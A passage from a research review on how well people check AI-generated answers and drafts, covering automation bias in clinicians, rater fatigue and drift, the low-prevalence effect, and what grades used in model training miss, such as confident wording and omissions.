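NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT. Training did not prevent the harm, but it may have reduced it, which the study could not test without an untrained group. Like the study by Dratsch and colleagues, it compared good advice with bad advice and had no group without advice.

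A model's own mistakes may have a different effect from planted ones. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors talk to simulated patients in 260 consultations. An AI assistant listened and suggested diagnoses. The doctors saw its suggestions in about half of the consultations, chosen at random. In the rest, the assistant still produced suggestions, but nobody saw them.

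Doctors who saw the assistant's wrong suggestion gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who didn't see it. Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would probably have happened anyway, because the cases that misled the assistant also misled doctors. Seeing the suggestion increased agreement by an estimated 17 percentage points, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

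The assistant also helped. Doctors who saw its suggestions included the right diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% for doctors who did not. The authors' listed affiliations include the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it could not use any other reference, so the benefit may be smaller in a real clinic.

In both trials, as in grading, a person had to decide whether to believe a model's text. But the doctors' main task was to produce a diagnosis, which gave them a reason to think the case through themselves.

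### Checking a model's facts

The evidence closest to grading for training comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked crowdworkers to judge whether sentences from the company's Gemini model were accurate. Some worked alone, while others saw parts of an AI assistant's output, which could include search results, quotations from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict and its confidence.

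The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure, and its verdict was right on only 60.5% of them. Jain and colleagues defined over-reliance as the extra mistakes people made, compared with unaided raters, on sentences the assistant got wrong.

Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were 79.3% accurate when the assistant was right, compared with 71.3% unaided. They did no worse than unaided raters when it was wrong (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict significantly lowered accuracy when the assistant was wrong, even though the instructions had warned that the verdict could be incorrect. It also raised accuracy to 86% when the assistant was right, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

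Both groups had the same quotations, so a lack of evidence can't explain the second group's extra mistakes. Either the verdict changed how people interpreted the quotations, or they stopped reading once they had a verdict. Showing one argument for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate" prevented the extra mistakes but didn't otherwise help.

The best form of help changed as raters gained practice. In a later round, individual raters working alone reached 82.7% accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences, up from 75.1%. The quotations no longer helped them with the difficult sentences, and showing them everything, including the verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

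### How people decide what to check

In a 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, 70% believed that language models make mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check the output at least some of the time, for instance by comparing it with other websites.

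These answers are people's own reports of their habits and don't measure how good their checks are. The programmers with the hidden defects could truthfully have said they checked more than nine times out of ten.

Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular AI users before their experiment, who said they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had done well so far. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, heard similar things from 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer more when an output is harder to verify, even though those are the outputs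 that most need a second opinion.

Much of this is sensible. A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the output is faulty, d is the chance that the check would reveal the fault, L is the loss the check would prevent and c is the cost of checking. If one answer in 50 is faulty and a five-minute check finds half of the faults, a person finds one fault for every 500 minutes of checking. That is worth it for medical advice but not for film recommendations.

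A rater paid by the item loses money by spending five minutes checking an answer, while the developer and its users bear the loss from a bad grade. Approving an answer unchecked may therefore be rational for the rater. Reviewers who catch bad grades can change this incentive, but only if they check the answers themselves.

### From simulations to practice

In everyday work, clinicians ignore most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed computer logs from 75 clinicians and support staff at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. Changing the prompts behind the drafts raised usage from 12% to 20%.

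It is unclear what the 19.4% figure means for checking, because it could be a share of all drafts or only of the messages that staff answered. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, so if the figure covers all drafts, staff used one for almost every message they did answer. The researchers call usage low, which suggests that they mean a share of the answered messages.

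If so, a faulty draft has to pass two hurdles before it reaches a patient. Someone must choose to use it and then fail to correct it. The share of messages sent with a serious fault from a draft is

(share of drafts with a fault) × (chance that someone uses such a draft) × (chance that the user misses the fault)

In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, 4 of the 18 drafts had a serious fault, all drafts counted as used, and clinicians missed 67% of the faults, so a serious fault got through in about 15% of drafts (4/18 × 1 × 0.67). If only one draft in 50 had a serious fault and clinicians used a fifth of all drafts, the same miss rate would give about 0.3%.

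But the miss rate is unlikely to stay the same. Clinicians may discard bad drafts more often than good ones, which would make the true figure lower. They may also become less alert when faults are rare, which would make it higher. The share of wrong advice was 22% in Biro's experiment, 30% in the test images of Dratsch and colleagues and 50% in the Pakistani trial's flawed group. Sánchez notes that the radiology figure is far above the error rates of systems in clinical use. None of those mistakes had consequences for a patient, so people may have taken less care than they would at work.

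Real-world mammography results are much better than the experiments might suggest. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening. Readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Cancers that surfaced between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. Some readers may have wrongly trusted the AI, but the gains outweighed any such harm.

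There is also evidence of harm in practice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. That is lower than the miss rates in most of the experiments, but still high for a mistake that led some patients to receive unnecessary drugs.

Low use of drafts offers protection in clinical work because a clinician can ignore a draft and write her own reply. An RLHF rater has to judge every answer she receives, so the second term in the formula is always 1, and any faults she misses affect the grade she gives.

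### Distrusting a machine that is right

Low use is also a problem if clinicians ignore drafts that are better than what they write. Researchers call this under-reliance, and it lowers accuracy whenever a person rejects correct advice in favour of her own worse judgment.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 to some of 50 doctors working through difficult cases. According to Sánchez, the doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using ordinary references. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or written poor prompts, but the trial did not test which explanation was right.

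*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that doctors examining the oesophagus with AI help disregarded a correct suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first decision even though the AI agreed with it. Experience made radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but it doesn't seem to ensure that people make good use of correct ones.

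Jain and colleagues' results show why no single level of trust works for every item. Ignoring the AI would have been a mistake overall, because it was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for an individual rater. But on the 280 sentences where it was unsure, it was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of unaided raters 71.3%, so following it there would have lowered accuracy. Among the difficult sentences that the AI got right, even raters who saw its full reasoning and verdict got about one in seven wrong.

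In training, a rater who rejects a correct answer teaches the reward model to score it lower, so telling raters to be more suspicious can backfire. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are right. A warning leads a rater to catch two more of the ten wrong answers, but also to reject 5% of the right answers she would otherwise have approved. She avoids two mistakes and makes about 4.5 new ones. The warning is still worthwhile if approving a wrong answer does more than 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it surely would for advice about an unconscious neighbour.

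## Fatigue and drift over long grading sessions

Most of the doctors and programmers in these experiments judged a few dozen items each, but a rater may grade answers for hours a day over several weeks. In that time her attention can fall, her standards can shift and she can discover shortcuts. Each change affects the labels differently.

Lost attention mostly adds random error to comparisons. Suppose a rater picks the better of two answers with probability p when she is alert, but chooses without reading on a share g of the pairs. Her chance of picking the better answer is then

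(1 − g)p + g/2

The agreement among InstructGPT's raters implies that a rater picks the better of two answers 84% of the time. If she guesses at random on a fifth of the pairs instead of reading them, that falls to 77%. She still picks the better answer most of the time, so the developer can make up for the loss by collecting more labels. Inattention does more damage when she passes or fails single answers, because a rater who approves answers without reading them errs only by passing bad ones, and collecting more labels doesn't correct that.

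If a rater's standards shift during a session, an answer that would pass in the morning can fail in the afternoon. Comparing two answers offers some protection. If the rater has become stricter by t, scores of a and b become a − t and b − t, and the difference is still a − b. But if she has started to care more about tone and less about accuracy, her choice between the answers can change too.

Raters who take shortcuts follow a rule instead of reading the answers. Repeating the last label produces long runs of identical labels, but always choosing the longer answer does not. If many raters always choose the longer answer, they make the same errors.

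### Three students and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga et al., 2026) followed three students who labelled tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The students trained on 65 tweets and discussed their disagreements, then labelled seven batches of 500 between mid-March and late May.

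The students' agreement on how to label the tweets fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With five labels to choose from, any two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. Agreement over the whole dataset was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" by convention but doesn't show the decline.

The average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4–1.5 tweets in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two students and weak for the third. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret it as a sign of labelling on autopilot, but attentive people produce runs too. If tweets arrive in random order and the labels have shares p₁, p₂ and p₃, the average run is about

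1 / (1 − p₁² − p₂² − p₃²)

The final dataset was roughly 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. A student who came to see 60% of tweets as neutral, 30% as negative and 10% as positive would average about 1.9, even if they read every tweet. The longer runs could therefore be due to inattention, a shift in standards or a different mix of tweets.

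Faster labeling explained little of the drop in agreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but the largest speed-up came in the second batch, when agreement was still high. The students also spent about as long on tweets they agreed about as on those they didn't. Tweet length made almost no difference either.

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three did so within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time have a similar context and level of energy. However, the students labelled the early batches closest together, so the effect of the time gap is hard to separate from that of weeks of accumulated work. Students who labelled a tweet within a minute of each other may also have been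 in the same room, where they could have discussed it even though the software hid their labels from one another.

The study included only three people, so it shows that agreement can fall sharply during a project but not how often this happens. Labelling a tweet is somewhat like scoring a single model answer, but it takes seconds and involves no judgment of quality.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) found no drop in agreement among people who identified techniques of social influence in longer texts. When they relabelled a set of texts later in the project, the average time per text fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, while agreement went from 0.319 to 0.327, a difference well within chance. Practice may have offset any fatigue. The texts took about as long to judge as a long model answer might, so this result is at least as relevant to grading as the decline among the three students.

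Standards can also change between sessions. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked which uses of a rhetorical device in research papers they found annoying. One annotator marked 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so gradual tiredness is an unlikely cause. The annotator may have returned with a lower threshold for annoyance, but this evidence comes from one person judging a matter of taste.

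### The order in which people mark essays

Marking students' work resembles scoring single model answers, and universities keep extensive records of it. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, analysed grades from a large American university and found that graders gave lower scores to work they reached later. They compared work marked by the same grader for the same assignment, and accounted for students' overall grades, gender and ethnicity.

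The university's software sorted submissions by surname, so the same students tended to come last. In alphabetical order, students whose surnames began with A came about 8th on average, and those with Z about 40th. FOX 7 Austin's *Study finds lower grades given to students* reports that students with surnames early in the alphabet gained 0.3 points out of 100, while those with late surnames lost 0.3. When graders chose to work from Z to A, the disadvantage moved to students with early surnames. This reversal is good evidence that the grading order caused the gap, rather than some difference between the students.

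A gap of 0.6 points is small for any one student, but it is systematic, so collecting more grades in the same order wouldn't remove it. The later grades may not be less accurate, since graders might get better at noticing common mistakes as they go. Pei and colleagues point out that students complained more often about grades given late in the sequence, but students with lower grades have more reason to complain. The graders' written comments also became more negative and less polite, which seems more like a sign of irritation than of getting better at noticing mistakes.

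The scores a grader gives can depend on the previous few essays as well as on the time spent grading. Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017, *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*) studied 88 experienced teachers who marked 67,500 English essays for a Chinese university entrance examination over five days. Software distributed the essays at random, and at least two teachers scored each one out of 20. Teachers who had given more high scores among the previous nine essays tended to score the next one higher. This effect was weaker for teachers with more marking experience.

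Earlier experiments had found the opposite effect, with students giving the same mediocre essays higher scores after marking poor essays than after marking good ones. Zhao and colleagues note that these markers were usually untrained and scored few essays, whereas professionals working quickly may mark semi-automatically and drift towards their recent scores. They cite a similar pattern in gymnastics at the 2004 Olympics, where the correlation between one athlete's score and the previous athlete's was 0.31 after accounting for the order of appearance, which would explain about a tenth of the remaining variation in scores.

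Either effect could influence raters who score model answers one at a time. Comparisons between two answers should be less affected, because whatever the rater has just read influences how she sees both.

### Attention over time

People get worse at noticing occasional signals during a long task, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. The psychologist Norman Mackworth first studied it in the laboratory in 1948, with people who watched or listened for brief signals. According to a review by Klein and Feltmate (2025), *The vigilance decrement*, he found that performance had clearly fallen after half an hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically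 begins within the first 20–35 minutes, with half of it occurring in the first 15.

Researchers still disagree about what changes over long sessions. People may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, become more reluctant to report a signal, or briefly stop paying attention. In an experiment described by Klein and Feltmate, people watched for words that named four-legged creatures. Some of the other words were lures that named different kinds of creature. When the researchers analysed all the words together, people seemed to get worse at telling targets from non-targets. When they analysed only targets and lures, that decline disappeared and only the growing reluctance to respond remained.

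In grading, lapses of attention add mostly random error to comparisons, while raters who grow reluctant to report faults all err towards passing bad answers.

Vigilance experiments are a poor match for grading in one respect. Their signals are brief, while material in a screening task stays in view until the person moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains. A rater who loses concentration can likewise reread the answer. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), which is closer to grading, reports signs of fatigue after an hour of labelling conversations. This suggests people tire when labelling text too, but it doesn't show how much their accuracy falls.

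### When mistakes become rare

As models make fewer mistakes, the remaining ones may become harder to catch. People who search for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the original experiment, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this effect depends on how common the targets are, not on how long the person has worked.

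*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but there was no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity). The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, a possible sign of publication bias.

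People may also stop searching sooner, or pay less attention to items that resemble the target. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several remedies that failed to eliminate the effect, including making people wait before they could answer and showing them which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

Suppose a rater checks 1,000 answers, of which 20% are wrong. She catches 90% of the wrong answers and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. A better language model then reduces the share of wrong answers to 1%. If her sensitivity stays the same but she requires more evidence before rejecting an answer, and so misses 30% of the wrong ones, the standard model of signal detection implies that she rejects only about 2% of the good ones.

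| Result for 1,000 answers | 20% wrong | 1% wrong, same threshold | 1% wrong, stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong answers caught | 180 (90%) | 9 (90%) | 7 (70%) |
| Wrong answers missed | 20 | 1 | 3 |
| Good answers rejected | 80 | 99 | 21 |

The share of errors she catches falls from 90% to 70%, but the number she misses also falls, from 20 to 3, so users are better off with the new model. The human check still contributes less than it did, because errors have become 20 times rarer while missed errors are only about seven times rarer.

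Demanding more evidence before rejecting an answer can be reasonable. With the old threshold, the rater would miss two fewer wrong answers but reject 78 more good ones. That trade is worth making only if approving a wrong answer does more than 39 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. It might be worth making for instructions about an unconscious neighbour, but not for most requests. These miss rates are illustrative, and nobody has established them for grading.

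The shift towards demanding more evidence was larger in experiments that told people after every item whether they had been right. Raters of model answers seldom get such feedback, so the shift may be weaker for them or even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people without feedback sorted items into categories one at a time. As one category became rarer, people started to include borderline cases in it. A rater who did this would begin to reject answers she used to accept.

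All the experiments in the meta-analysis involved visual search. In a related task in *You shall not pass*, people compared faces to detect fake IDs and made more errors on whichever case was rarer, even when it made up 20% of the total. The evidence for text is more limited. Kaspersky describes an experiment in which 33 students handled emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% carried malware. The rarer the attacks, the harder they were to spot. But each student handled only 300 emails, so those in the 1% group saw just three attacks.

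No one seems to have varied the error rate of model-written text and measured how many errors human raters miss. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers were less likely to fix a hidden defect when the previous task had none. This fits the low-prevalence effect, but the numbers were very small.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied the error rate in AI drafts, but with an AI model as the reviewer. The model was told that a full check would take 27 minutes and a missed error would lose 10 hours, so checking saved time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. It usually checked either everything or nothing, and switched near that rate. But the model was also told the error rate, whereas a human rater has to infer it from the answers she sees and may need many answers to notice that it has changed.

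### Fatigue and shortcuts in writing

Writers get tired too, though there is little direct evidence about people who write demonstrations. The closest example is the graders at the American university, whose comments became harsher as they worked through the pile. If a demonstration writer became curt in the same way, the model would learn to be curt.

Writers can also hand the work to a language model. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise a medical abstract, and estimated that the workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the 46 summaries. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found a rate of 33–35% among 168 workers on another platform, Prolific.

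Fatigue can't explain these figures, since nearly everyone wrote a single summary. More likely, workers used models because they could earn the same money with less effort. In a follow-up with 720 workers, asking them not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image they couldn't copy together reduced estimated use from 28% to 16%.

These estimates date from the summer of 2023, and summarising an abstract is unusually easy to delegate to AI, so they may be a poor guide to current rates among specialists who write demonstrations. Still, contractors in Cox's follow-up lost their jobs for using AI, which shows that the problem also occurs in model training.

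### Spotting careless work

A careless demonstration should be easier to detect than a careless grade, because the developer can read the answer and see that it is two lines long or copied from the prompt. A grade that prefers answer A looks the same whether the rater spent five minutes on it or none.

The 2023 studies only partly support this contrast, because reviewers can see poor writing in a demonstration but may not notice that a machine wrote a competent one. A classifier that Veselovsky and colleagues built for their summarising task was 99% accurate in testing, but GPTZero, a general-purpose detector, detected only six of ten machine-written summaries. On Prolific, the summaries that the classifier flagged as machine-written kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it classified as human-written. A reviewer looking for sloppy work would probably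 have preferred the flagged summaries. They were also much more alike, which a reviewer would notice only by reading many of them.

Comparing a rater's grades with a careful rater's can also reveal careless grading, given enough grades. If careful raters agree with each other on 73% of comparisons, as InstructGPT's did, a rater who guesses every time will agree with them on only 50%. About 40 shared comparisons are enough to detect that gap at three standard errors. But a rater who guesses on only a fifth of the pairs will agree 68% of the time, and detecting her takes about 900 shared comparisons. Hidden test items can also detect careless grading.

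Other signals are less dependable. Speed did not reveal which Setswana labels were disputed, and long runs can occur by chance. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, whose model of rater state allows for shared fatigue, note that the preference datasets available to researchers often include timestamps but don't reliably identify raters. These datasets also usually lack records of breaks, workload and time on task. Outside researchers therefore can't easily tell a tired rater from one who had difficult items, though the company that collected the grades may be able to.

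Comparing raters' grades can't reveal a shortcut that most raters share, and may even flag the one rater who reads carefully. A developer who doubts a demonstration can have an expert reread it, but checking a grade requires the expert to grade the answers again.

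## What graders notice and what they leave out of a grade

Even a rater who reads every word carefully has to reduce what she notices to one number or a choice between A and B. An answer can be accurate and kind but also badly organised and too long, so the grade leaves out some of what she noticed, along with anything she missed.

### From many qualities to one score

Suppose a rater starts from full marks and deducts points for faults. Over many answers, the average cost of a particular fault is

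(chance that she notices it) × (points she deducts when she does)

Suppose a grader takes off two points for a factual error but notices only one in five. Each factual error then lowers the score by 0.4 points on average. If she takes off half a point for a spelling mistake and always notices it, each spelling mistake lowers the score by 0.5. A reward model trained on her scores will penalize spelling mistakes slightly more than factual errors, although she thinks factual errors are worse. She needs help finding factual errors, and reminding her that they matter won't help much.

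A grader sometimes misses a fault because she never reads that far. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) asked 300 crowdworkers to choose the more helpful of two model answers. The screen blurred all the text except the words under the mouse, which let the researchers record what each person read. The workers skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and more in the answer they rejected (21.7 words on average) than in the one they chose (15.6). Many seem to have made up their minds partway through. They also reread the chosen answer more often than the rejected one.

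Stopping early is sensible if the first lines of an answer are nonsense. Pairs of workers who agreed had read about as much of the text as pairs who disagreed, and de Langis and colleagues infer that skimming doesn't necessarily harm quality. But agreement is weak evidence of quality, because two people who both skip the last paragraph will both miss an error in it. The task was almost the same as grading for training, except that workers had to reveal the text with a mouse, which slowed some of them down and may have encouraged them to skip.

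### Overall scores and specific errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested which faults affect the overall score people give a text. They collected 900 texts: news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from four language models, along with reference versions from the original datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, and inconsistency with the request (for example, a summary that changes what the article said). A separate group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

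The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Six of the ten kinds had an effect, and the four that didn't were the rarest. Refusals lowered scores the most, much more than factual errors or inconsistencies did.

The regression can't show whether the scoring group overlooked factual errors or noticed them and didn't mind. The group probably overlooked many of them, because even the workers whose job was to find errors had trouble finding factual ones. Those workers' agreement was 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect, but 0.64 for factual errors. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence per pair of texts and typically more than £13 an hour, so most spent less than three minutes checking two texts for every kind of error. The factual errors they marked were probably the obvious ones.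 If so, the regression overstates how much an ordinary factual error lowers a score.

First impressions also affected which specific errors workers marked. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included some texts that a model had written for a different request. Workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, even though being off topic doesn't make a text false or inconsistent. Apparently, their low opinion of the text as a whole led them to find more errors in it.

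None of the ten kinds of error was missing content, so the experiment can't show how well overall scores reflect it.

An appendix describes a possible priming effect. The workers who marked errors also gave overall scores, and these correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the other group's scores did. Hosking and colleagues conclude that looking for particular errors makes people give those errors more weight. If so, a checklist could lead graders to count some of the qualities they would otherwise leave out of a grade.

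That explanation is plausible, but the correlations would probably have been higher even without priming. When a worker wrongly believes that a text contains an error, she marks the error and lowers her score, but this doesn't affect another worker's score. Comparing both groups' scores with a third group's error marks would have been a fairer test. The list of errors also had little effect on average scores, which changed by at most 0.13 points for any of the four models or the reference texts.

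### Confident wording

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers again looked for errors, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out refusals, which the cautious instruction made much more common.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
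|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the authoritative answers (2.2%), where the researchers found the most (24.6%). Judging by their percentages, the researchers probably checked only about 50 to 60 answers of each type and found errors in 6, 12 and 14 of them, so we can't be sure that authoritative answers contained more errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which may have biased them. Even so, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large for a few disputed cases to explain. Complex language didn't have the same effect on crowdworkers, who marked about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones.

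Answers that sounded more assertive received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be partly because good answers tend to sound assertive. Either way, a reward model trained on the scores could learn to favour an assertive tone. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with equally good scores, but the models differed in too many other ways for this to show that RLHF was the cause.

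### Later evidence on errors and style

*Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) suggests that the result depends on who is grading. GPT-4 wrote twelve versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions. Some contained planted factual errors, some had bad spelling or grammar, and half were about 50 words long instead of 100. Raters compared the versions in pairs, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess.

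The ratings imply that crowdworkers favoured a correct answer over one of the same length with about three major factual errors only 59% of the time, counting a tie as half. Expert raters, who all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, did so 83% of the time. The errors were fairly obvious, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Crowdworkers even rated the answers with errors above correct ones half as long, though the experts didn't.

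Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This improved GPT-4's judgments but didn't significantly improve the crowdworkers'. Separate questions stop a rater from giving accuracy too little weight in an overall score, but they don't help her recognise an error.

Two papers from 2025 confirm that people miss factual errors. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* describes a recheck of 500 summaries that were labelled factually consistent in an earlier dataset, DeFacto. A language model suggested possible errors for people to confirm or reject, and they found inconsistencies in 128 of the summaries. *Plausibility as Failure* reports that evaluators became worse at recognising chatbots' errors as the answers became more fluent and plausible.

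Newer data also show the strong dislike of refusals. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva et al. found that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing models, tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. An earlier version of that work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that just five to ten concepts accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. A concept can be as superficial as whether an answer has multiple paragraphs with headers.

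Specialists may be less easily impressed by how an answer looks. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two model answers to a scientific question. These raters slightly preferred answers with fewer citations, even though citations could make an answer look well supported. When the difference in citation count rose by one standard deviation, the chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points for the answer with more citations. A similar increase in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance by 1.8 points. Length had no significant effect.

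These raters could open the cited sources, but the choices alone don't show how often they did.

### Missing content

A rater can notice a false statement by doubting a sentence in front of her, but she has to think of a defibrillator herself to notice that an answer about the unconscious neighbour never mentions one. The answer reads just as smoothly without it. A second answer that mentions a defibrillator may remind her, but if both leave it out, the omission doesn't affect how she compares them.

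Automated graders are much worse at finding missing content than false content. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can check a clinical note against the transcript of the consultation. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes. Each pair had a clean note, which they had corrected against the transcript, and a copy with one fault. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact that the transcript established, and in the other 202 it contained something added or altered.

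The experiment tested eight versions of the grader, which differed in whether they checked completeness as well as accuracy, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they judged a note once or eight times. Each version was measured by how often it scored the faulty note below its clean counterpart, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The results were 0.79–0.94 on notes with added or altered content and 0.50–0.63 on notes with omissions.

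In practice, a grader has no clean version of the same note to compare against. When the graders judged single notes, none flagged omissions reliably enough to be useful. Two versions that gave yes-or-no verdicts on completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions but also 32% of the clean ones, so asking a grader to look for missing content mostly made it flag more notes overall.

Performance improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. This replaces the open question of whether anything is missing with a series of closed questions about whether each fact is there. One version still caught only 36.9% of omissions, while flagging 6.2% of clean notes. The lead author's company runs automated graders of this kind, though the results do not favor them.

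People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues point out that physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as objective errors, although they missed most of both. Fox's team did not test human reviewers, so this compares different tasks. Scheurer's contractors also had no trouble thinking of missing content, since most of their criticisms were about what a summary covered. But they had the original post in front of them, whereas a rater grading first aid advice has only her own knowledge.

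The benchmark is most relevant to training in which a model grades answers against a rubric. The grader can use a rubric to check whether an answer mentions a defibrillator, which is a closed question, but not to catch an omission the rubric's writer didn't anticipate. Writers do leave things out. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with the transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger of the two collections, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. Some of these omissions may have been reasonable, because a good note doesn't repeat everything a patient says.

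### Standards that change during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that people often don't know what they are looking for until they start grading. They watched nine practitioners use a tool for building automatic checks of model outputs. The standard task was to judge how well a model picked out well-known people and other entities from 100 tweets. Participants chose criteria and marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that matched their marks.

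Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also changed their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, but the tool didn't let them do so partway through grading. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. For example, two participants at first rejected any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

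Seeing the outputs may have lowered the participants' standards. The task had not changed, and they had learned only how the model tended to behave. If raters relax their standards in this way during model training, they will start approving the model's most regular faults, and training will no longer correct those faults.

The other reading is that participants discovered standards nobody could have stated before seeing the outputs. The prompt told the model not to extract hashtags, but some outputs included "Nike" when the tweet contained "#Nike". After seeing these outputs, one participant had to decide whether the rule covered the name without the symbol. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers who revise a marking scheme after seeing students' common mistakes. Someone writing a demonstration might never have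 to make such a decision, because she writes only one version.

The criteria that participants wanted to add fit the second reading better, since each would give an output one more way to fail. The relaxed rule about proper nouns looks more like lowered standards, though the original rule may have been too strict. The study can't show which reading is right because it had no group that set its criteria without seeing outputs, and no measure of whether the revised criteria were better. A more direct test would show one group many faulty outputs and another group few, then have both grade the same new set. If seeing many faulty outputs lowers standards, the first group should approve more of the new ones.

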